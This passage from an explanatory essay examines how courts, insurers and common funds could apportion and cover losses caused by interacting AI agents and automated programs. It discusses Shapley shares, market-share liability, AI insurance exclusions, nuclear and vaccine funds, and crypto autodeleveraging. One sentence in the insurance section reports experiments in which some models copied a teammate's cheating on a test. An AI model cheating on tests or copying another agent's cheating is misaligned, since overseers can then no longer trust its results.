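Courts often avoid dividing a loss, at least at first. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the whole loss from any liable party, which can then ask the others to contribute. Under *several liability*, each party pays only its own share. The difference matters most when one party cannot pay. If the bakery goes bankrupt, joint and several liability lets the restorer recover the whole loss in the second room from the landlord, while several liability leaves the restorer to bear the bakery's share. Joint and several liability therefore protects victims from deployers that operate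 through companies with few assets, but it makes the other deployers cover the unpaid shares.

A court would probably not make the florist pay for the second room, because the mist did no damage there. In *Sienkiewicz*, Lord Phillips noted that English courts likewise divide responsibility for diseases that worsen with each exposure, such as asbestosis, so that each employer pays only for its part. The restorer could therefore claim up to $120,000 from the landlord and up to $60,000 from each of the others, but no more than $120,000 in total. These limits equal the but-for savings, which work here as ceilings on what each party owes, though not as shares of the loss.

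Sometimes the victim cannot prove which party did the damage. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters both fired at a quail in the direction of a third hunter, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. Each man was about equally likely to have fired it, so Summers could not show that either one probably had. The Supreme Court of California shifted the burden of proof to the two hunters, "each to absolve himself if he can". Neither could, so each was liable for the whole injury.

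The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug sold to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed a tumour. About 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years nobody could tell which had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a share of her damages equal to its share of the market unless it proved it had not made the pills.

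*Market-share liability* makes sense when there are many victims. If 1,000 women each lose $100,000, a company with 30 per cent of the market pays $30 million, which is roughly the harm its own pills caused. In a single case, though, a company may have to pay a woman it very probably never harmed, as Justice Richardson objected in his dissent.

The rule also depended on all the companies using the same formula. It might suit a case in which five companies host copies of one AI model and the victim cannot tell whose copy she dealt with. It would be a poor way to divide the losses of 6 May, because a firm with 30 per cent of the trading could have had the least harmful program in the market. Errors in the shares also cannot average out over a single crash.

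English judges faced a similar problem with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002), the House of Lords heard claims by workers who had breathed in asbestos dust in several jobs and could not show which job had made them ill. It held that an employer was liable if it had wrongly exposed a worker to the dust and so materially increased his risk. In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's payment to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma the same year and made each employer liable for the whole loss. In *Sienkiewicz*, an employer had to pay in full even though it had added only 18 per cent to the asbestos that the victim would have breathed anyway.

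In all of these cases the defendants had been careless, or the claimants said they had. It seemed fairer for careless people to bear the uncertainty than for their victims to bear it. This argument does not apply to deployers who took all due care, although a legislature that made them strictly liable could extend the same rules to them.

### Shapley's method

A business that has paid the restorer will want the others to contribute. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published a method for dividing what a group produces together, and *How to Share Joint Liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) applies it to the law of damages. If the programs started one after another, each could be charged for the loss it added when it started. Since the order is arbitrary, the method averages each program's charge over every possible order.

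Three programs can start in six orders. The table gives the loss that each one adds, in thousands of dollars.

| Order of starting | Landlord | Florist | Bakery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord, florist, bakery | 0 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Landlord, bakery, florist | 0 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Florist, landlord, bakery | 60 | 0 | 60 | 120 |
| Florist, bakery, landlord | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Bakery, landlord, florist | 60 | 60 | 0 | 120 |
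| Bakery, florist, landlord | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| **Average** | **60** | **30** | **30** | **120** |

In the third row, for example, the florist's mist does nothing while the ventilation is on. The landlord's program then turns the ventilation off, which ruins the first room, and the bakery's steam ruins the second.

The shares always add up to the loss. In every order the loss starts at zero and ends at 120, so the amounts added along the way total 120, and so does their average. In general, if *v*(*S*) is the loss when only the programs in group *S* run, and there are *n* programs, the share of program *i* is

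φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every group *S* that does not include *i*. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the programs in *S* start before *i*.

A quicker way to check the answer is to split the loss for each room equally between the two parties that ruined it together. The landlord and the florist each pay 30 for the first room, and the landlord and the bakery each pay 30 for the second. The landlord pays twice as much as either of the others because its program was involved in both rooms.

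Napel and Welter (2022), in *Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, argue for Shapley's method from a few conditions that seem fair. For example, two firms whose participation had the same effect on the harm should pay the same, and what each firm pays should not depend on whether a court deals with several losses separately or together. No other method meets all their conditions. They write about price-fixing, where European law already makes each cartel member liable for the whole loss and then divides it by "relative responsibility". Courts could also apply the method to harms from emergent interactions, but no European rule requires them to.

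Shapley shares measure only causal contribution, so they leave out fault, size and benefit. The landlord pays 60 whether it ignored complaints about damp for a year or had an engineer inspect the rooms every month. It also pays 60 whether it is a large property company or a local charity, and whether turning off the ventilation saved it $50 or $50,000. The savings would matter to anyone who agrees with Keating that burdens should follow benefits.

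Dehez and Ferey can account for fault by giving the parties different weights. If a court considers the landlord twice as much at fault as each of the others, the landlord pays two-thirds of the loss in each room, or 80 in total, and the others pay 20 each. The method does not determine the weights, so the judge still has to decide how bad each party's conduct was. As in the example of the two greenhouses, shares that add up to the loss can also leave each firm with too little reason to hold back.

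### Nights that never happened

The calculation uses the loss from every possible combination of programs, but on the morning after the loss, people have seen only what happened when all three acted. An engineer with a humidity meter could test the other combinations in the market hall in a week. Such testing may be impossible when the interactions are large or chaotic, or when they involve programs that learn.

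The number of combinations doubles with each added program. Three programs have 8 combinations, counting the one in which none runs, and the 16 high-frequency traders of 6 May have 65,536. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining how groups of AI agents behave, reduces the work by testing a random sample of combinations. But each test still requires running the agents, or good copies of them, together.

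The same combination may also cause a different loss each time. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies Shapley's method to systems whose outcomes depend on chance. One way is to use average losses. If two trading agents lose nothing in nine runs out of ten and $600,000 in the tenth, their average loss is $60,000. Dividing that average between them is a reasonable way to share a risk, but it does not establish what either agent contributed on the day of the harm.

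A mistake about one combination of programs can change everyone's share. Suppose an expert estimates that the landlord's and florist's programs would have caused a loss of 100 without the bakery's, instead of 60. The total loss is still 120, but this change to a hypothetical case reduces the bakery's share from 30 to about 17.

Learning makes it harder to work out each system's share of a loss. If a purchasing agent has traded with two others for a year, the other two have adapted to it. Switching it off on the day of the harm would not show how they would have behaved if they had never traded with it.

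In *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler interaction, in which robots and pedestrians move around a grid. Each period, an agent has 17 possible moves: it can stay where it is or move up to four squares in one of four directions. An earlier measure by some of the same researchers counts how many of one agent's moves another agent blocks by moving instead of standing still. If two agents block the same moves, removing either one unblocks none of them, so both score zero, like the drones on the shelf.

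George and colleagues measure what groups of agents block together. In one scenario, a robot cuts across the paths of seven pedestrians. It restricted three of them by the individual measure and all seven by the group measure. Their method then ranks the agents in tiers, starting with agents and groups that restrict somebody by themselves and then adding those that have an effect only in combination with the earlier ones. The ranking in that scenario was very close to the one from Shapley's method, and the tiered method may take less computing.

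Ranking the agents helps identify who was involved, but it does not determine how much each party owes. George and colleagues suggest using Shapley's method to set penalties once the tiers have identified the agents involved. They had to choose what each agent would otherwise have done, and in every scenario they assumed it would have stood still. That assumption is natural on a pavement but less so in a market, where a firm that needs to sell will probably find another way to do it. Their simulated agents did not learn or react to one another, and the researchers deliberately set aside knowledge and intention.

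### Logs, identities and default rules

Investigators need to know which systems took part before they can divide a loss among them. Srinivasan notes that when agents from different companies pass work to one another, they usually leave no record that would let a court reconstruct what happened. She proposes that regulators require a log entry at every handoff, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity linked to its developer, because the log is of little use if investigators can't tell whose agent acted.

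Much of the technology exists. The OpenTelemetry project has published a standard way to record what agents do, and the US standards agency NIST began an initiative in February 2026 with agent identity as a priority. Srinivasan thinks the missing part is a law requiring companies to use such tools.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a large table that scores each party's responsibility for each harm in several respects. Each score can be based on evidence about what caused the harm if there are full records, but otherwise the table only lists the parties involved.

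Such records can show who was present, what each agent received and sent, and in what order. A firm can use them to clear itself if its drone landed after the shelf had fallen, just as one drug company left Sindell's case by showing that it had not made DES until after she was born. The records can also reveal an ordinary fault that looked like an emergent interaction.

But the two pharmacy chains' programs interacted only through the wholesaler's stock, so a log of handoffs between agents would be empty. Traders who react to the same prices are in a similar position. In such cases the most useful records are those of the wholesaler or the exchange, which has the orders from every side.

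Even complete records do not show what would have happened without one of the parties. Researchers had very detailed records of 6 May and still disagree about what caused the crash. To test what would have happened, investigators also need saved copies of the programs, which firms could deposit in confidence. Such copies would have been enough to replay the deterministic programs in the Singapore case, but for a chaotic market they would give only a range of possible results.

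Lawmakers have to decide how much fault should count and whether the firm that gained most should pay most, because logs can't determine either. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) takes company law as a model, because company law makes a firm liable as a single body instead of dividing blame among its employees. This could work for agents that one organisation runs together, but the law would have to create such a body for agents that meet by chance.

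Srinivasan suggests that lawmakers choose a default rule for agents that combined without a human's direct approval. The rule could make all the developers jointly and severally liable, divide the loss in proportion to fault, or presume that the developer of the agent that assigned the work is mainly responsible. Dividing the loss by fault does not work if nobody was at fault. The presumption would spare the victim from tracing a long chain of agents, but no agent was in charge in either the market hall or the drug shortage case.

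An equal split is a cruder default. In the market hall, each business would pay $40,000, which is $20,000 less than the landlord's Shapley share and $10,000 more than the florist's or the bakery's. The florist and the bakery could be allowed to prove that a different division is right, but they would gain only $20,000 between them, so it would not be worth spending $50,000 on experts. Whichever rule applies, the restorer should not have to wait while the businesses argue. The court in *Summers* quoted the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore on defendants who had certainly done all the damage between them: "let them be the ones to apportion it among themselves."

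## Insurance and common funds

If the violin restorer insured his stock, his insurer pays for the violins, takes over his claims against the landlord, the florist and the bakery, and later settles with their insurers what share each will pay. A *common fund*, which the participants in a risky activity pay into, can also compensate victims early. Both insurance and common funds can cover a harm that was nobody's fault, but they struggle when too many people suffer losses at once, which can easily happen when the harm comes from systems that interact.

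### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer needs many customers, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six other conditions. The loss must be accidental. The insurer must be able to estimate its probability and size. Losses must be independent of one another, and the largest possible loss must have a limit. The premium must suit both sides, and the customer must not cause the loss on purpose or grow careless because of the cover. An emergent interaction easily meets the first condition because nobody planned it, but it meets the probability and independence conditions much less well.

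Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a loss of 100 in a year. The expected total is 1,000 × 0.01 × 100 = 1,000, so a premium of 1 per policy covers the average. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the total, which measures how far it typically strays from the average, is

100 × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 315

An insurer that starts each year with 2,000 would run out of money less than once in 500 years.

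If all 1,000 policyholders instead suffer the loss together or not at all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 100,000 in the other year. The average annual payout is still 1,000, but the standard deviation is 100,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 9,950. An insurer with 2,000 goes bankrupt the first time the loss occurs. At 1,000 a year, premiums would take a century to build up the 100,000 it needs.

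Most real cases are somewhere in between. If any two policies have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation is

100 × √(9.9 × (1 + 999ρ))

For 1,000 policies, a correlation of only 0.01 between losses raises the standard deviation of total losses from 315 to about 1,043, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 3,161. Selling more policies then does little to reduce the risk per policy. Going from 1,000 policies to a million reduces the standard deviation per policy from 0.3 to 0.01 when losses are independent, but with a correlation of 0.1 it stays at about 3.1 or 3.2, roughly three times the premium.

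Losses from AI agents can be correlated for at least two reasons. First, many agents run on the same few models. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so a flaw in one company's update can reach thousands of insured firms at once. Second, agents interact. Trading programs built on different models can still lose money in the same crash because they all react to the same prices.

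Differences between models make it less likely that all agents will fail together. Trout and colleagues point out that each provider offers several families of models, and that most developers keep a backup from another provider. Variety would also have helped in Vaid's experiments, where some models copied a teammate's cheating and another reported the faulty test every time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a case where agents' failures are partly linked. It calculates that one agent on its own needs $2,245 of capital against losses. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needs only $153, but if all 256 share a base model, each needs $782. Pooling still helps the second fleet, though it needs about five times as much capital as the first. These figures come from the paper's assumptions, not from insurance claims.

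Uncertainty about the probability of a loss makes the total more variable, as correlation does, even if the losses are independent. Suppose the insurer of the 1,000 policies thinks the chance of a loss is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 1.9 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent and the expected total 1,000, but the standard deviation rises from 315 to about 953. If the true chance is 1.9 per cent, the insurer has charged too little for every policy, and selling more of them adds to the expected shortfall.

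Insurers usually estimate the probability of a loss from past claims. That is hard with AI agents because the length of the tasks they can finish alone has been doubling about every four months, so last year's claims came from systems quite different from today's. But insurers have priced risks with little data before. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers priced accidents very accurately by the 1970s, helped by engineers who inspected the plants.

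An inspector can find a worn valve by examining one reactor, but could not have predicted the drug shortage by studying one pharmacy chain's program. An insurer that covers both chains may be the only firm that can ask each for its trigger, and it has a reason to ask because it might have to pay on both policies.

### Exclusions and new policies

Many insurers have been covering AI without having decided to. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that do not mention AI. The industry calls this *silent coverage*. It leaves the insured firm unsure whether it is covered, and the insurer has not charged for the risk. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI and that claims under them could lead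 to disputes.

Other insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which supplies American insurers with standard policy wording, issued optional exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. The broad form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). That last category includes defamation. A narrower form, CG 40 48, removes cover only for that category (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025).

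Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the forms' broad definition of generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses. The pharmacy chains' programs were not trained on data, so the exclusion would not apply to them. But suppose the second chain replaced its program with an agent built on a language model, and a patient became seriously ill because she did not get the antibiotic. The second chain's insurer could then refuse to pay for an order that it would have covered the year before, while the first chain would still be insured. The patient might be compensated only if a court let her collect the whole loss from the first chain.

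*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August 2026 there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no state-licensed product to replace the lost cover. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle has an interest in the matter because brokers make money by arranging cover, but the example of the two chains suggests that he is right.

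A small market has developed for policies that expressly cover AI. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured against models becoming less accurate over time. Armilla, which launched liability cover in April 2025 with backing from Lloyd's of London, emphasises false statements by AI, and Coalition emphasises deepfakes. Leung and colleagues relied on what insurers advertise, and they caution that their comparison does not predict which claims insurers would pay.

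The separate AI policies have limits of up to $50 million, according to Trout and colleagues, which is enough for most firms' ordinary mistakes but far less than the largest companies would want. Insurers also commonly exclude large failures at the company that supplied the underlying model. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by Leung and colleagues, says insurers can absorb one very large loss at one customer, but not a provider's mistake that leads to "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Trout and colleagues support this exclusion for now, and add that without good logs an insurer often can't tell whether a loss came from the model or from how the customer set it up.

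They leave open how a policy should treat harm from interactions between agents. One difficulty is deciding whether the harm counts as one event or several. Suppose a firm's policy pays up to $1 million per event, and its purchasing agent gets into a loop with other agents that costs 40 customers $100,000 each. The insurer pays $1 million if that counts as one event and $4 million if it counts as 40. Billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

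Trout and colleagues think AI cover in the billions is possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Some of them work for insurers, and Trout's employer sells AI insurance, which is a reason to discount their optimism somewhat. Their explanation of why insurers keep coverage limits low is more convincing because it goes against their commercial interest.

### Funds for reactors, injuries and vaccines

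Lawmakers and industries have set up common funds for several risks that ordinary insurance handled badly. The funds differ mainly in who pays, who can claim, and what happens if the money runs out.

| Fund | Who pays in | Who may claim | Does fault matter? | If the money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear scheme | Reactor owners, partly after the accident | Members of the public | Not after a severe release | Congress decides whether to add more |
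| New Zealand accident compensation | Employers, workers, vehicle owners and taxpayers | Anyone injured in an accident there | No | The government can raise levies |
| US vaccine fund | Buyers of vaccines, through a tax on doses | People injured by the vaccines it covers | No | Claimants wait their turn |
| Clearing-house default fund | The clearing house's members | The clearing house, to pay traders it owes | No | Members may have to pay more |
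| Crypto exchange's insurance fund | The exchange and its traders | The exchange, to pay traders it owes | No | The exchange closes winning positions |

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because electricity companies would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them. Under the current rules, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each reactor site has $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, whether or not their reactor was involved. With a possible 5 per cent surcharge, the insurance and the owners' payments total about $16.3 billion, which is the limit of the owners' liability.

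Victims of a severe release from a nuclear reactor don't have to work out whether the operator, a supplier or a contractor was at fault. The reactor's owner takes on all the liability and must waive most defences, including the defence that an unforeseeable event intervened. A similar rule for AI agents would prevent defendants from avoiding liability because nobody could have predicted the harm, though lawmakers would first have to decide who is liable when two firms' systems interact.

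After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurance adjusters immediately gave evacuated families money for living expenses, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The insurers paid about $71 million in total, and no American accident has used the second layer of coverage. A disaster on the scale of Fukushima, where damage to the public passed $90 billion, would exhaust both layers. Money from the second layer would also arrive slowly. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take over six years.

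The scheme depends on the other owners still being able to pay. That is a reasonable assumption for reactors, which rarely fail together. But if a bad update to a shared model shut down every deployer's business at once, the firms that were supposed to pay the victims would be in financial trouble themselves.

New Zealand has a much broader fund. Since 1974, its Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) has covered injuries at home, at work and on the road, regardless of fault (McRobie, 2025, *Scheme update*). In return, people give up the right to sue for compensation when they are injured. Mondaq's *High Court reaffirms New Zealand's stance on suing for personal injury* reports that a judge called this exchange a social contract. Injured people may still sue for exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct.

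If the woman who had a seizure between two flashing signs had broken her wrist in Wellington, New Zealand's accident compensation scheme (ACC) would have paid for her treatment and most of her lost wages. She would not have had to find out why she fell. But the man who lost $4,760 on his shares would have got nothing, because the scheme covers only injuries.

New Zealand's accident compensation scheme is funded by levies on wages, payrolls and vehicles, along with taxes and investment income. A government notice in the New Zealand Gazette projects that the fund for injuries at work will start the 2025/26 levy year with assets worth 127 per cent of expected claim costs, falling to 118 per cent two years later because levies are lower than the cost of new claims. The government can raise levies when the surplus shrinks, and employers have to pay them, whereas a private insurer that raised its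 prices might lose customers.

Vaccine injuries are closer to harms from AI interactions in one respect, because a careful manufacturer can make a good vaccine that still hurts a few people nobody could have identified beforehand. Since 1988 the US vaccine fund has collected a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. The compensation programme it pays for publishes a table of injuries and time limits. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus shot, for example, the programme presumes the shot caused it. People with an injury not in the table can still claim, but they have to prove the cause. If the fund ever ran out, claimants would be paid in the order their cases ended.

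An AI fund could use a similar table. The fund might presume that automated ordering caused a shortage if several programs had placed unusually large orders in the previous day. The table would help later victims of each kind of interaction more than the first, because someone has to work out what happened before that kind can be added to the table.

### Clearing houses and the crypto crash

Financial markets have funds that pay within days. A *clearing house* stands between buyers and sellers, so that if one side can't pay, the other still gets the money. It first uses the collateral the defaulting trader deposited. If that is not enough, it uses some of its own capital and then a default fund, to which all its members contribute.

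By September 2018 a Norwegian trader, Einar Aas, had bet heavily that German and Nordic electricity prices would move closer together. On 10 September the gap widened by 17 times the usual amount, and he could not provide the extra collateral that Nasdaq Clearing demanded. After it sold off his positions, the loss exceeded his collateral by €114 million. FIA's *Deconstructing default* reports that Nasdaq paid €7 million of this and its members' default fund paid the other €107 million. A member that had supplied a tenth of the fund would have lost about €10.7 million on a bet it had no part in. *Nasdaq Clearing fined $36 million in Sweden over 2018 trader default* (Buli, 2021) reports that members had two business days to refill the fund or face default themselves.

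The fund was big enough partly by luck. It held only €74 million on 1 March, according to Reuters' *High stakes* (2018), but €166 million in September, after Nasdaq had raised it twice over the summer. At its March size, the fund and Nasdaq's first €7 million would have fallen €33 million short, though Nasdaq had further reserves. The collateral rules were also too lenient. According to BIS Quarterly Review's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), Nasdaq had halved part of the collateral it required from Aas because it assumed that the two prices would keep moving together. An insurer would have to make a similar assumption about how AI agents behave in a crisis.

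The crypto crash of October 2025 showed what can happen when such a fund runs out. Many crypto traders use *perpetual futures*, bets on a coin's price that have no end date and need only a small deposit. If a bet goes badly, the exchange closes it automatically before the deposit is gone. These closures can push the price further in the same direction and trigger more closures. If prices move too fast, some traders end up owing more than they deposited, and the exchange covers the difference from an insurance fund.

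*Autodeleveraging* (2025) reports that the losses emptied these funds at several exchanges on 10 and 11 October. The exchanges then turned to *autodeleveraging*, which *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) defines as taking profits from winning positions, by a fixed rule, to cover a shortfall. On 10 October the exchange Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way, many within five minutes, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026).

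Most exchanges choose whose positions to close first by multiplying each trader's profit by their *leverage*, the size of the bet relative to the deposit. A trader with a profit of 500 and a leverage of 10 scores 5,000, and one with a profit of 2,000 and a leverage of 2 scores 4,000. The exchange therefore closes the first trader's position before the second's, despite her smaller profit. This puts more of the burden on people who took bigger risks with borrowed money, but it can hurt careful traders too. Suppose someone owns coins and has bet on a fall in their price to protect himself against losses. If the exchange closes the bet halfway through a crash, he still owns the coins but has no protection against the rest of the fall.

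Traders could at least read the rule beforehand, whereas in 2010 the exchanges chose the threshold for cancelling trades only after the crash. But it is odd to make people pay because they were winning, and affected traders have often threatened to sue. *Autodeleveraging* reports that the total value of open bets on Hyperliquid was still nearly 50 per cent lower after the crash, while at some competitors it had recovered. Traders may have left for other reasons, but an exchange that keeps its fund small can't assume that they will stay after it makes them pay.

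A clearing house's fund and an exchange's fund both protect the traders in a market, but neither pays outsiders. If two trading agents emptied the market for a crop and a bakery could no longer buy flour, a fund like these would pay the agents' trading partners but not the bakery. To cover such victims, an agent marketplace would have to write them into its rules and charge its members enough to pay them.

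### Government as the last insurer

Private insurers and funds can cover many small losses and a few large ones. Trout and colleagues estimate that private markets can cover at most roughly $50 billion for a single catastrophe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers quickly excluded terrorism from their policies. Building projects stopped and airlines could not fly until governments intervened. Trout and colleagues think a large AI disaster could have a similar effect.

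Under one proposal, ordinary insurers would pay first, then a mutual (an insurer that the frontier AI companies own together), and the government would cover any losses beyond that. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) also separates a private layer for ordinary harms from a public or pooled layer for shocks that affect every customer of a provider. In its example, there is a 1 per cent chance of a bad update that costs each customer $50,000. With 100,000 customers, the expected loss is $50 million, which a large provider might set aside, but the actual loss would be $5 billion if the update went wrong.

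An earlier proposal, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), starts from the observation that a government can't credibly promise to refuse help to a vital industry or its victims. The government is therefore already the insurer of last resort, but it collects no premium. Trout would make developers pay the government a fee, based on the estimated risk, each time they train a model above a certain size, and the government would cover the disasters that nobody else could. Nuclear operators once paid fees for government cover that depended only on a plant's maximum power, and Trout criticises these because running a plant more carefully did not lower them.

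The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, who have a reason to understate it. Trout suggests a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards experts whose answer is more common than the respondents predicted. If 30 per cent of experts say that a disaster has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance, but on average they predicted that only 15 per cent would say so, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, each expert then does best by answering honestly if most of the others are honest. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when it sets that developer's fee.

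The fees would help pay for safety research. Trout would add public money to the developers' own contributions by a formula that favours projects with many backers:

total for a project = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

where each *c* is one developer's contribution. If one developer gives $100, the project gets $100. If four developers give $25 each, it gets (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)² = $400, of which the government pays $300. Research on how different companies' agents behave together would suit this formula well, because it benefits all of them and no single company has much reason to pay for it.

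Trout argues that developers would respond better to a fee they know in advance than to Weil's punitive damages, which depend on a jury. That seems right if the estimates are accurate. But experts may all overlook the same danger, and a survey of them can't reveal it. The fee also depends on the model, not on where deployers use it. Two developers could pay the right fee for their models and still not foresee that a pair of ordering agents built on them would empty a warehouse. And as Trout acknowledges, no government could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed society.

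### Whether cover makes firms careless

A firm that knows somebody else will pay has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Insurers reduce it by making customers pay the first part of each loss, inspecting them, and charging riskier customers more. There is some evidence that this works. Malpractice premiums for American anaesthetists rose in the 1970s. In response, insurers and anaesthetists began pooling claims data in the mid-1980s to find out what was killing patients, and the insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 per cent for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment probably caused part of the fall.

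Government rescue is harder to control because it often comes without a contract. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses *charity hazard*, the danger that firms take less care because they expect the state to rescue them. This could happen with frontier AI only if a disaster were big enough to force a government response and the industry important enough that the government would want to save it. Charging firms for government cover in advance, with safety conditions attached, is at least better than providing it free.

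Sharing costs also means that careful firms may subsidise careless ones. Suppose 100 firms join a fund, and each might cause a loss of $100,000. Half are careful and have a 1 per cent chance of causing that loss, while the other half have a 3 per cent chance. An equal contribution of $2,000 covers the average expected loss, but each careful firm pays $1,000 more than its own expected loss. If membership is voluntary, the careful firms leave, and the contribution rises to $3,000.

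The usual remedy is to make membership compulsory and base contributions on risk, so that the careful firms pay $1,000 and the others $3,000. ACC has tried this for larger employers by adjusting their levies according to their claims records. This is not easy to get right, and in a consultation ACC (2024) proposed changing how much other businesses subsidised the employers in this system. A University of Auckland briefing asks whether the scheme's safety incentives work at all, and notes that no other country has adopted the whole model.

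When AI systems interact, a firm's risk also depends on what other firms are running. A fund could charge firms more for using the same model as everyone else, because that adds to correlated losses, or for connecting an agent to strangers' agents without a spending limit. It could give a discount to firms that let it test their programs together. Nobody has the claims data to set these prices precisely, but even rough prices would give the second pharmacy chain a reason to add an order limit.

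Equal shares give each reactor owner a good reason to care how the others run their plants, because it might have to pay for their accidents. After Three Mile Island, the owners set up an institute that sends experienced operators to inspect one another's reactors. Trading firms would be less willing to let rivals look at their programs, so they would need an independent inspector.

### Paying without answering

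A common fund can pay a victim without anyone explaining what happened. If the woman with the broken wrist claims from a fund like ACC's, the claims handler treats her injury as a fall in the street, approves the payment and closes the file. Nobody questions the shopkeepers, and both signs keep flashing. On Kiener's view the shopkeepers still owe her an answer, but she can no longer sue to get one.

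Lawsuits are not very good at establishing what went wrong either. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that after an accident, insurers and firms often put lawyers in charge and keep investigators' findings hidden in case they help a plaintiff. A firm has less reason to hide the truth if telling it can't lose the firm a lawsuit. A fund that pays regardless of fault could therefore learn more than a court, provided someone has a duty to investigate.

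Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers require a structured report on the causes before they settle a major claim. When an interaction causes the harm, every firm involved would have to hand over its records, and the report would have to go to the victim as well as the insurer. The victim should be paid first, so that the investigation doesn't become another reason for delay. Fully investigating a small claim would cost more than the claim. But a fund's records of where and when people are hurt could reveal three falls between the same two shops, a pattern no single victim could see.

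A fund can also recover its money from anyone later found to be at fault. Suppose a fund pays $500,000 to the woman in the wheelchair who had to go round two delivery robots, and an investigator then finds that one of the firms ignored all four complaints it had received about blocked pavements. The fund can demand the $500,000 from that firm, and the careful firm pays only its normal contribution. The woman doesn't have to prove anything or wait for the investigation to finish. This requires lawmakers to preserve the fund's right to sue even if they take away the victim's.

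In the Nasdaq case, the members' money covered the loss within days. The Swedish regulator then investigated the clearing house and took more than two years to reach its findings. In 2021 it fined the clearing house 300 million kronor, about $36 million, for failings in its operations.
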